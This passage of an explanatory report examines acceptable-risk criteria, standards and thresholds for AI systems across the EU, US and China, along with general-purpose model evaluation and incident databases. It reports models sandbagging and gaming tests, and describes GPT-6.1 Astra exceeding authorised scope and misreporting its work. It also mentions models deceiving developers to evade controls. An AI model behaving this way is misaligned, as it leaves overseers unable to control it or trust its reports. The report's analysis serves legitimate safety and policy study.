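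Article 9 does not mention benefits, which makes the last step harder to apply. Withholding the detector because it causes six late diagnoses per 10,000 patients would harm patients if doctors working without it would have caused twelve. Medical-device law explicitly lets manufacturers weigh risks against benefits to patients. Providers of high-risk systems outside medicine need another basis for the comparison. They can use the draft standard's instruction to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art when deciding whether a system is fit for the market.

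Harm to fundamental rights is even harder to judge by probability and severity. If a hiring program rejects 1 in 1,000 applicants because of their ethnicity, the employer can't defend the discrimination by pointing out that it is rare. The JRC treats fundamental rights as new to product safety standards, and the draft standard has a separate annex on setting criteria for them.

### Who decides, and who checks

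Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not state who decides this, and in practice the provider does. The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels. It makes management responsible for the policy behind these criteria, so a developer should not be able to decide alone, on the day of the test, what risk is acceptable.

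Requiring a criterion to be objective does not determine how strict it must be. A provider that tolerates at most 10 late diagnoses per 10,000 patients has an objective criterion, because anyone with the data can check whether the detector meets it, and so does a provider that tolerates at most 1. The draft includes an annex on the evidence that should support such criteria, but evidence about how often harm occurs cannot settle how much harm people should accept.

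Whether anyone else checks the provider's judgement depends on the product. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act borrows its method from European product-safety law, which requires a manufacturer to show that a product conforms to the rules before selling it. Buscemi and colleagues describe the Act's two routes for doing this. Either the provider assesses its own system, which is called internal control, or the assessment is done by a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved.

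For most uses in Annex III, including sorting job applications, providers assess their own systems through internal control. Only the annex's biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, may need a notified body, and their providers can still use internal control if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. For products in Annex I, the assessment procedure depends on the law covering that product. The melanoma detector would probably need a notified body because medical-device law would require one.

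A notified body reads the provider's paperwork and can ask for further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's testing, it must run adequate tests itself. It also needs the right expertise. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act, notified bodies apply for approval using a list of codes. To assess the detector, a body would need the codes for medical devices and for machine-learning systems that process images. AI agents share a code with other "emerging AI technologies".

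Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments keep this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies either standards that cover all of the Act's technical requirements or common specifications, which the European Commission can adopt where standards are missing. No manufacturer could do this in December 2026 because the standards for those requirements were unfinished.

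Article 82 also allows national authorities to demand changes to a system already on sale if it complies with the Act but still presents a risk. They can therefore overrule the provider's judgement, though they will usually do so only after something has gone wrong or someone has complained.

The refund agent needs none of these assessments because it is not high-risk. Even if it were, the shop's €8,000 loss would not count under the draft standard, which excludes risks faced by organisations. The draft covers property damage only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

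### The European standards in December 2026

According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance only with the requirements that the standard covers. By December 2026, only one standard gave any such presumption.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
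| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, out for comment in 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (previously accuracy and robustness) | Draft |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

EN 18286 sets out how providers should organise their work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect when the Official Journal published the European Commission's decision in October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard mainly supports compliance with Article 17, on quality management, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." A provider can have excellent testing procedures and still produce a detector that misses a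 third of melanomas, though the procedures should at least ensure that someone notices the failure.

Of the standards, prEN 18228, on risk management, bears most directly on acceptable risk. Its drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft went out for comment in May 2026. Germany's comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute.

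CEN-CENELEC has shortened the usual procedure for some delayed AI standards. According to its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the formal vote if the national members approve it at the comment stage, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a serious flaw that a hospital finds in a draft may remain in the published standard.

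Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind, and the numbering makes this easy to miss. prEN 18229-2 originally covered both subjects. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, still describes it that way and gives 6 January 2026 as the end of a comment period. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* has the old title above a summary that mentions only transparency. Someone who read only the title could expect a draft on accuracy in January 2027, when DIN plans to publish the transparency draft.

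Accuracy has moved to part 4 and robustness to part 5. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects and lists no draft for either. The accuracy standard will contain requirements and guidance but will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is therefore unlikely to set a minimum recall for melanoma detectors. A separate standard on evaluating computer-vision systems, prEN 18281, may be more specific about how to measure recall.

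The first high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took roughly a year from the start of its comment stage to legal effect. At the same pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would need to go out for comment around the end of 2026 to be ready in time. Otherwise providers will have to show compliance without a harmonised standard on either subject, though the European Commission could adopt common specifications instead.

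### Later dates and exempt products

The European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026, partly because the standards were late and partly because many countries had not yet set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
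|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many products will not have to comply even then. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of the detector before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

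The exemption spares companies from reassessing products already in use, but it can also discourage them from improving those products. Suppose a provider could retrain an exempt detector to find more melanomas on dark skin. If regulators count the retraining as a significant change, the improved detector has to meet every requirement, even though the provider could keep selling the old one without meeting them.

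The amendments may also remove some duties for products that other laws already cover. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product law protects people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15 do, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. Medical-device law alone could then govern how the detector's manufacturer judges risk. The manufacturer would avoid two overlapping assessments, but patients would be worse off if medical-device law does not deal with problems such as drift and deliberately altered images.

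### No pass marks in the United States, several in China

In the United States, the best-known general guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It defines risk much as the AI Act does, but includes harm to organisations, so a shop that followed it would count its €8,000 in overpaid refunds as harm.

The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats the first, "valid and reliable", as the basis for the others. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Validity and reliability include accuracy and robustness. The framework asks organisations to demonstrate validity and reliability before deployment, document where the results may not generalise, and then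 decide whether to go ahead.

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable, just as the draft European standard leaves each provider to set its own criteria. But a provider of a high-risk system in the EU will have to write its criteria down and may have to defend them to an authority. Buscemi and colleagues note that NIST's framework gives high-level guidance but does not match the EU's legal duties, so following it would not prove compliance with the Act. The US has binding rules for particular products, such as the FDA's for medical devices.

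China's national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, includes numerical thresholds. It covers services that produce text, images or other content for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and most of its content comes from a 2024 technical document. The standard is formally a recommended one, but companies must register many public services with the authorities, and the security assessment for registration relies on it.

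| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
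| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These figures mostly measure whether content is permissible rather than correct. An answer is acceptable if it avoids 31 listed risks, including undermining state power, discrimination, and violating someone's privacy or copyright. Only two of the 31, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, deal directly with poor performance, and they concern services with special safety needs, such as medical advice. A general chatbot that invented people's birthdays could therefore score well over 90 percent.

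The two limits on refusals are both needed, because a chatbot could pass the first by refusing everything and the second by answering everything. A regulator who set a minimum recall for melanoma detectors would need to set a minimum specificity for the same reason.

A service can pass or fail by luck, because the test uses a sample of 300 questions. A service that would refuse 93 percent of all such questions falls short of the 95 percent mark, but it would still pass about one test in ten. Results are also hard to compare between services, because providers build their own banks of test questions. A service that scores 92 percent may be safer than one that scores 96 percent on easier questions.

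### Should regulators fix the thresholds?

European officials have so far decided against setting general thresholds for acceptable performance. In its October 2024 brief, the JRC doubted that standards could prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted standards to ensure that the metrics and thresholds each provider chooses are "demonstrably appropriate and effective".

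A fixed threshold would make the rules more predictable. A small company may spend years developing a melanoma detector without knowing whether a recall of 90 percent will satisfy its notified body. With a published minimum, it would know the required recall before it started. Buyers would also find products easier to compare. Under the draft standard, one provider could accept ten late diagnoses per 10,000 patients and another only one, yet both detectors could carry the same mark of conformity.

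A fixed threshold would also simplify enforcement. If the law required a system to achieve at least 90 percent recall, an authority could prove a violation with one well-designed test. Without a threshold, the authority has to show that the provider's own criteria were unreasonable, and the provider usually has more data and engineers than the authority.

The main argument against thresholds is that the same score can carry very different risks in different settings. The detector with a 2 percent error rate caused 3 late diagnoses in a clinic with an attentive nurse and 10 in a clinic that told patients not to come back. A threshold strict enough for the second clinic might keep a useful product out of the first. This is a good reason to set thresholds for a product in a specified setting, but a weaker reason to have none, because the provider already has to specify the setting when it declares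 the product's intended purpose.

Providers can also game a threshold by retaking the test. Suppose a regulator requires 90 percent on 1,000 questions. A service that would get 88 percent of all such questions right has about a 3 percent chance of passing one test. If the provider may try 20 times with new questions and submit its best result, the chance rises to roughly 40 percent. A regulator can prevent this by running the test itself, keeping the questions secret and limiting the number of attempts. But that takes staff and money, and most high-risk systems in the EU will go through internal control, where the provider runs the tests.

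Thresholds can go out of date quickly, particularly for general-purpose models. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, every leading model scored below 1 percent in March 2026, and one scored 100 percent in November with the adapted setup. A pass mark of 50 percent would have excluded every model in the spring and been of little use to a regulator by the end of the year. Thresholds last longer in fields that change slowly. An old minimum there may be too low, but it still excludes the worst products. For example, the FDA's 2018 goals for IDx-DR would still keep a poor retinal screening program off the market, because the disease and the way specialists grade it have changed far less than language models have.

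The case for fixed thresholds is strongest for products like the melanoma detector and the retinal screening system. Each does one job in a known setting, and specialists can check its answers. A regulator could set a minimum recall and specificity, require testing on enough patients to make the result reliable, and revise the figures every few years. For rare disasters, such as deaths caused by driverless cars, a maximum rate can work only if the regulator accepts a safety case as evidence.

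Accuracy thresholds are poorly suited to hiring programs. Employers never find out how well rejected applicants would have done, so nobody can calculate how many rejections were mistakes. A regulator could still set a limit on how often the program gives two different answers to the same application, since measuring that doesn't require knowing which answer was right.

For general chatbots, pass marks make sense only for narrow failures that testers can define clearly, such as giving instructions for a weapon. China's approach is reasonable in this respect, although the test results would be more informative if every provider faced the same secret questions. A single pass mark for overall competence would average scores for medical advice, trivia and code, so a service could pass while giving dangerous medical advice.

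Galisai (2026), a white paper on the European standards, proposes much the same division of labour as Tamponi and colleagues do for robustness, with sector profiles setting the thresholds and acceptance criteria. The weakness is that providers will set their own thresholds until someone writes the profiles. The 2026 amendments require the European Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. Such a standard for medical devices could set a minimum recall for melanoma detectors, but the amendments do not require it to include any numbers.

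## General-purpose models: too little capability and too much

Other companies use the language model inside the shop's refund agent to summarise contracts, tutor children and write software. Under product-safety law, a system is judged against the purpose its provider states, but the developer of such a model has no single purpose for it. The model may also be able to do things that most people would rather it could not, such as breaking into computers, so a low test score is sometimes desirable.

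### No single purpose to test against

Suppose a model answers 99 percent of questions correctly in nine fields and 59 percent in medicine. Its average across the ten fields is 95 percent, which doesn't match its accuracy in any of them. A hospital needs to know the medical figure and what happens after a wrong answer. If a doctor checks every answer, 59 percent might be tolerable. The model's developer cannot set an acceptable error rate for every hospital, law firm and shop that might use it.

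*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the first step of risk management, in which an organisation defines what the system is for, who will use it and where the system ends. Companies adapt general-purpose models and build them into other products, so the same firm may be a developer, a seller and a customer. There is no standard way to list which products depend on which models.

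EU lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations on the AI Act. A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model has to show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. The model's developer has to give that company documentation about what the model can and cannot do. This division is sensible, but each side still lacks some information it needs. The company may not learn what changed in the latest version of the model, and the developer doesn't know the company's customers.

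Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen this gap. They also think the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) fit agents poorly, though robustness fits best. For example, an AI travel agent might book the right flight but cancel the customer's hotel along the way. A test that checks only the flight would count this as a success.

Developers of the most capable models mostly manage risk with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Older industries limit the risk of harm directly. The British nuclear industry, for example, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk, because it leaves out who might misuse the model and how well potential victims can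 defend themselves. But testers can find out whether a new language model can write a working attack, while nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths it will cause per year.

### Two ways to read a low score

When a skin-cancer detector does badly on a test, the clinic should worry. When a language model does badly on a test of cyberattacks, its developer may be relieved. The argument for reading the two scores in opposite ways depends on what people do next. For the detector, it goes like this:

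1. If the score is low, the clinic does not buy the detector.
2. If the score understates the detector's ability, patients go without a useful tool. If it overstates it, the clinic relies on a detector that misses melanomas.
3. Relying on a bad detector is worse than going without a good one, because doctors will keep examining moles either way.
4. So it is more cautious to underestimate the detector.

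For the language model, the first step is different:

1. If the score is low, the developer releases the model with only ordinary safeguards.
2. If the score understates the model's ability, criminals get a capable hacking tool. If it overstates it, the developer pays for safeguards it did not need and honest users wait longer.
3. Arming criminals is worse than a delay, because the developer can relax its safeguards later but cannot undo a break-in.
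4. So it is more cautious to overestimate the model.

The third premise is the weakest in both versions. In a region with no dermatologists, going without the detector is the worse outcome because nobody else would examine the moles. Overestimating a model's hacking ability also harms people if it keeps the model from those who would have used it to find and repair security flaws. A security firm choosing a model for that work would interpret a low score as the clinic does. How a score should be interpreted therefore depends on the decision it will inform, and the same test may inform several decisions.

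Which end of the confidence interval to plan for depends on whether the concern is too little capability or too much. A careful clinic would plan for the lowest recall in its detector's interval. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a cyberattack, its measured success rate is zero, but the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, and a careful developer would plan for that higher rate.

The incentives also reverse. The detector's provider wants a high score and will look for the settings that produce one, whereas a developer whose model faces restrictions if it scores well has less reason to look. The model may also underperform on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), guided by over 100 independent experts, adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore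 go unnoticed until after release.

OpenAI's policy follows the second reading. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

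GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety testing. When the model came out in September, only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber capabilities. This restriction lets some defenders use the capabilities behind a high score, while the developer treats the score as a reason to limit access for everyone else.

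### Capable of harm, but unreliable

Many models would succeed at a harmful task occasionally, rather than simply having or lacking the dangerous capability, as assumed so far. If a model can break into a company's network but fails 99 times out of 100, the failures might seem to protect the company.

A model's low success rate limits its use in attacks only while attempts are expensive. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a successful attack costs c / p on average. At $500 per attempt and a 1 percent success rate, a break-in costs about $50,000, which is more than most small firms' customer records are worth to a thief. If the price falls to $5 per attempt, a break-in costs about $500, even if the model's success rate stays the same.

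A shop needs its refund agent to succeed every time, which pass^k measures, but an attacker needs a model to succeed only once, which pass@k measures. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 1 in 100 million chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so it is too unreliable to work alone. But it has a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

The calculation makes three assumptions: that attempts are independent, that the attacker can tell when one has worked, and that failures have no consequences. Real defenders can make the last assumption false. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the company, which then shuts the attacker out. The chance of breaking in before that happens is

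p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With a 1 percent success rate and a 5 percent chance of detection per failure, the attacker gets in about 17 percent of the time, even with unlimited attempts. The company is much safer than if nobody were watching. But if the attacker tries 100 companies with the same defences, he can expect to get into about 17 of them.

A model's errors limit harm more when someone has to carry out its advice in the physical world. An amateur trying to make a dangerous chemical would need new materials and more laboratory time for each attempt, and might not know which instruction was wrong. A low success rate is therefore more reassuring for chemical weapons than for cyberattacks, though it is less reassuring if the model can also help the amateur find the mistake.

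Unreliability can also add to the harm. An attack program meant to disable one company's computers might spread to a hospital's. So a developer cannot estimate the risk just by multiplying the damage an attacker intends by the model's success rate.

### What the EU code of practice covers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules for these models. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code must always assess four such risks:

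- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Hallucination and unreliable performance are not on that list, but an appendix to the code includes them among the model "propensities" that can be sources of systemic risk. A company should therefore consider whether its model's mistakes could contribute to a large-scale harm. However, the code does not set a maximum rate for mistakes such as inventing court cases.

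The code also requires companies to define levels of systemic risk in terms of what a model can do. They may also consider the model's propensities, but do not have to. A company could thus meet the code's requirements with detailed thresholds for hacking ability and none for reliability.

The Act leaves ordinary mistakes to the rules for finished systems, which is defensible because the consequences of a mistake depend on how the system is used. But neither those rules nor the ones for general-purpose models require anyone to measure the error rate of a system that is not high-risk, such as the refund agent. Gardhouse and colleagues find the reverse imbalance for deliberate misuse, since the Act itself contains little about it but the code requires extensive measures to prevent it.

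### What California's SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault,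 extortion or theft if a person did it.

This leaves out most of the failures that accuracy and reliability tests measure. If a model's bad tax advice cost 10 million people $200 each, the $2 billion in losses would not count, because they would not come from a single incident or from any of the listed kinds of conduct. Bad medical advice that killed 60 patients one at a time would not count either. The law sets no minimum accuracy or reliability and leaves these cases to other laws, such as those on consumer protection and negligence.

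Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Companies can write one document for both the EU code and California's SB 53. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework matches the company's practices to both. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes loss of control as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and includes the same crimes as SB 53. Reliability here refers to human control over the model, so a model that gets a third of its answers wrong could still be easy to direct and shut down.

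### Five kinds of unreliability

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, has a section on ordinary unreliability alongside the one on loss of control. It defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, and sorts failures into five categories.

| Category | Example from the report |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Inventing precedents in a legal brief |
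| Basic reasoning failure | Getting a calculation wrong |
| Failure on unfamiliar inputs | Misclassifying a picture when the background lighting changes |
| Tool use failure | Sending a user's private picture to an outside service |
| Multi-agent failure | Mismanaging a shared resource because each agent pursues its own goal |

The first three categories apply to all AI systems, and the last two to agents and groups of agents. The categories overlap. For example, an agent that sends the wrong refund may have misread the policy, met an unusual request or misused the payment tool, and a tester who sees only the payment cannot tell which. Inconsistency has no category of its own, so if a model sometimes answers the same question correctly and sometimes doesn't, testers would have to classify the failure under one of the other categories.

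Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical uses require. Developers can train models on difficult inputs, let them look up facts in a database, or test agents in a restricted environment before release. These methods make failures rarer but usually do not eliminate them. Good exam results do not guarantee reliability either. Leading models could pass medical exams, but in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions.

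Some of the report's statements about capability are already out of date. In February it said that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent time horizon of 3.1 hours on METR's software tasks. The report also said that leading systems struggled to count objects in a picture. The best models now correctly answer nearly all the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try, although most of the remaining errors involve vision.

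The conclusion about critical uses has held up better. Those same models did clearly worse when they had to be right every time, and Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in agents' consistency. High reliability may still be possible. IDx-DR met its goals for one narrow medical task, and Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but each of these systems has a single job that its developers could test it on.

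The report also names several gaps in the evidence. Tests of agents' reliability are few and not standardised. Some failures, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only once people use a system, so testing before release cannot rule them out. Researchers studied groups of software agents long before language models, but it is unclear how much of that work still applies. There is little evidence from real use about how agents fail together, for example because they share an underlying model. Rabanser and colleagues' twelve metrics help with the gap in reliability testing, but they cover only single agents on two benchmarks.

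### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October that was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not reliable enough to release safely (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

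GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. In the first, on staying within authorised scope, it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. In the second, on honesty about its own work, it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.

Jain described these as poor results on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. A lack of capability or robustness could also have caused the behaviour, and a tester could try to distinguish these causes from misalignment.

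A lack of capability here would mean that the model could not recognise when it needed permission. A tester could check this by asking it which of its planned actions the user had authorised, as with the agent that refunded nearly everyone. The model's greater skill at long tasks does not show that it has this ability, since a model can be good at completing tasks but still fail to notice when it has gone beyond what it was asked to do.

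If the problem were robustness, the model would respect limits in ordinary conditions but exceed them when something changed. It might obey "do not touch the customer database" in a ten-step task but lose track of it in a 500-step task. The tester could vary the task's length and the wording of the limit to see whether violations became more common.

An alignment failure is the best explanation if the model interprets the limit correctly and still has it in its context but exceeds it anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks more than it penalised unauthorised steps. The false reports could help to distinguish this from confusion. If a tester finds 100 false reports, and about half claim work the model never did while the rest omit harmless work it did, the model may have lost track of its actions. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation if 95 of the 100 conceal an unauthorised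 action.

On the public evidence, the scope problem is most plausibly an alignment failure, since "pushing ahead" suggests a model that gives too much weight to finishing. The case for calling the false reports deception is weaker, because a language model can also hallucinate about its own actions. The explanation matters to the engineers because it determines whether they need to teach the model to recognise limits, test it in more varied conditions or change what its training rewards. It matters much less to a user whose files the model has deleted, because on any of the three explanations the system observably did not do what the user intended.

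Greater capability can make the same failure rate more serious. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in one action out of 100. If a user must approve each step, most of those actions never happen. If the model works alone through 200 steps, it has an 87 percent chance of exceeding its authority at least once. A model that can finish longer tasks therefore has to be more reliable at each step to remain as safe as a weaker one.

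OpenAI also judged the model partly by comparing it with its predecessor. Ziosi and colleagues call the difference in risk from such a baseline "marginal risk" and warn that the baseline can drift. If each new model were allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the tenth successor would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Refusing to release a model that is worse than the last, as OpenAI did here, prevents that drift but does not show that the predecessor was safe enough.

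A safety case would have to address that question. On the day the Journal's story appeared, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for results. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before.

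## Failures recorded in use, and where researchers and regulators look

Some failures appear only after a system has gone on sale, so regulators also need records of what happens in use. Most of these records list AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident, roughly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. It counts injuries, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, and damage to property or the environment as harm.

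Incidents and failures often occur separately. If a fraudster clones a man's voice to ask his grandmother for money, that is an incident, although the software did what its user intended. If the skin-cancer detector refers a patient with a harmless mole, it has failed, but few people would call the unnecessary appointment an incident. Definitions of "incident" also differ, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that three of the incidents it cites might not qualify under some of them.

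### Why an incident count is not a failure rate

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

Recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

Suppose people use a product 1 million times in its first year, it harms someone once in 1,000 uses, and 1 percent of the harms reach a database. The database gains 10 incidents. The next year people use the product 4 million times, it harms someone once in 2,000 uses, and journalists have become interested, so 2 percent of the harms reach the database. The database gains 40 incidents, four times as many as the year before, although each use is now half as likely to harm someone.

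How often an AI system is used is rarely public. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* counts incidents in the AI Incident Database by deployer and puts Tesla first, with 39, or 6 percent. This doesn't show that Tesla's systems fail more often than other companies', because the database doesn't record how many miles Tesla's cars drove.

Databases of this kind are also selective, because they hold only what someone has made public or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, databases built from news stories contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. For example, news outlets may never report on a refund agent that underpays thousands of customers by €20 each.

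Even when an incident is recorded, its cause is often unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. For example, a news story about an AI agent that gave a wrong refund is unlikely to reveal whether the agent misread the policy or the database was out of date. Companies can find out more, and are expected to under newer rules. Under a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories would give the authorities a root cause analysis of each serious incident.

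Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three quantities for one kind of harm. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged these acts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate events among them, without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 |
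| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The researchers estimate that the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, so the almost tenfold rise in entries overstates how much the problem grew. They also estimate that the rate of harmful conversations nearly halved, which suggests that safeguards improved, but more people received a harmful response than the year before.

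The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, including those designed as companions, which may behave quite differently. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell at 59 percent, and the probability that both rose at 10 percent. In the remaining 32 percent of their simulations, the trend was too weak to classify.

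### A quarter of incidents, according to a language model

In a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, 253 of the 988 classified incidents (26 percent) had the MIT label "lack of capability or robustness". This was the largest subcategory, ahead of fraud and scams with 193 and unfair discrimination with 115.

A language model assigned these labels in a self-described proof of concept. It put 253 of the 261 incidents in the wider domain of system safety and failures into this subcategory, leaving eight for the other four, which include AI pursuing its own goals and a lack of transparency. Such incidents may really be that rare, or the model may be defaulting to this label for anything that looks like a malfunction, especially since news reports seldom contain enough detail to tell inability from misalignment.

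*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot in which the MIT researchers who run the labelling tested it. Two expert reviewers classified ten incidents independently and then agreed on a final label for each, which the researchers compared with the labels from eight language models. On the 24 subcategories, the best models agreed with the final labels slightly less often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other, a difference of about one incident. The reviewers often disagreed, and their agreement on how severe the harm was scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

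After the researchers rewrote the part of the instructions that had caused the most trouble, one model matched the human level on every classification. But they had used the same ten incidents to make the revision, so the result may overstate how well the model would do on new incidents. They plan to test the labels on a larger set. For now, it is reasonable to say that about a quarter of the database falls into this category, but the claim that it is the largest category needs more caution.

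Lack of capability or robustness is no longer the largest category in the fuller set of incidents behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, and its share of incidents has fallen every year since 2021. Fraud and scams account for 329 of the roughly 1,200 incidents, more than the whole domain of system safety and failures, which makes up 22 percent.

The fall in the share of incidents that are malfunctions is weak evidence that AI systems have become more reliable. If a database gains 50 malfunctions every year while the number of frauds rises from 50 to 150, malfunctions drop from half of the new incidents to a quarter. Something similar seems to have happened, since malicious use made up 57 percent of the incidents reported for 2025.

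### Crash reports, recalls and court decisions

Regulators and courts keep records that depend less on journalists. Three of them cover different kinds of AI failure.

| Record | How an event gets into it | What one can divide by | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | A company reports a crash | Miles driven, if the company publishes them | Near misses, and crashes the company does not learn about |
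| US recalls of AI medical devices | A manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device | Number of authorised devices, but not of patients | Errors that nobody traces to the device |
| Court decisions on invented material | A judge notices it and writes about it | Nothing, as nobody counts filings written with AI | Inventions that nobody checks, and subtler mistakes |

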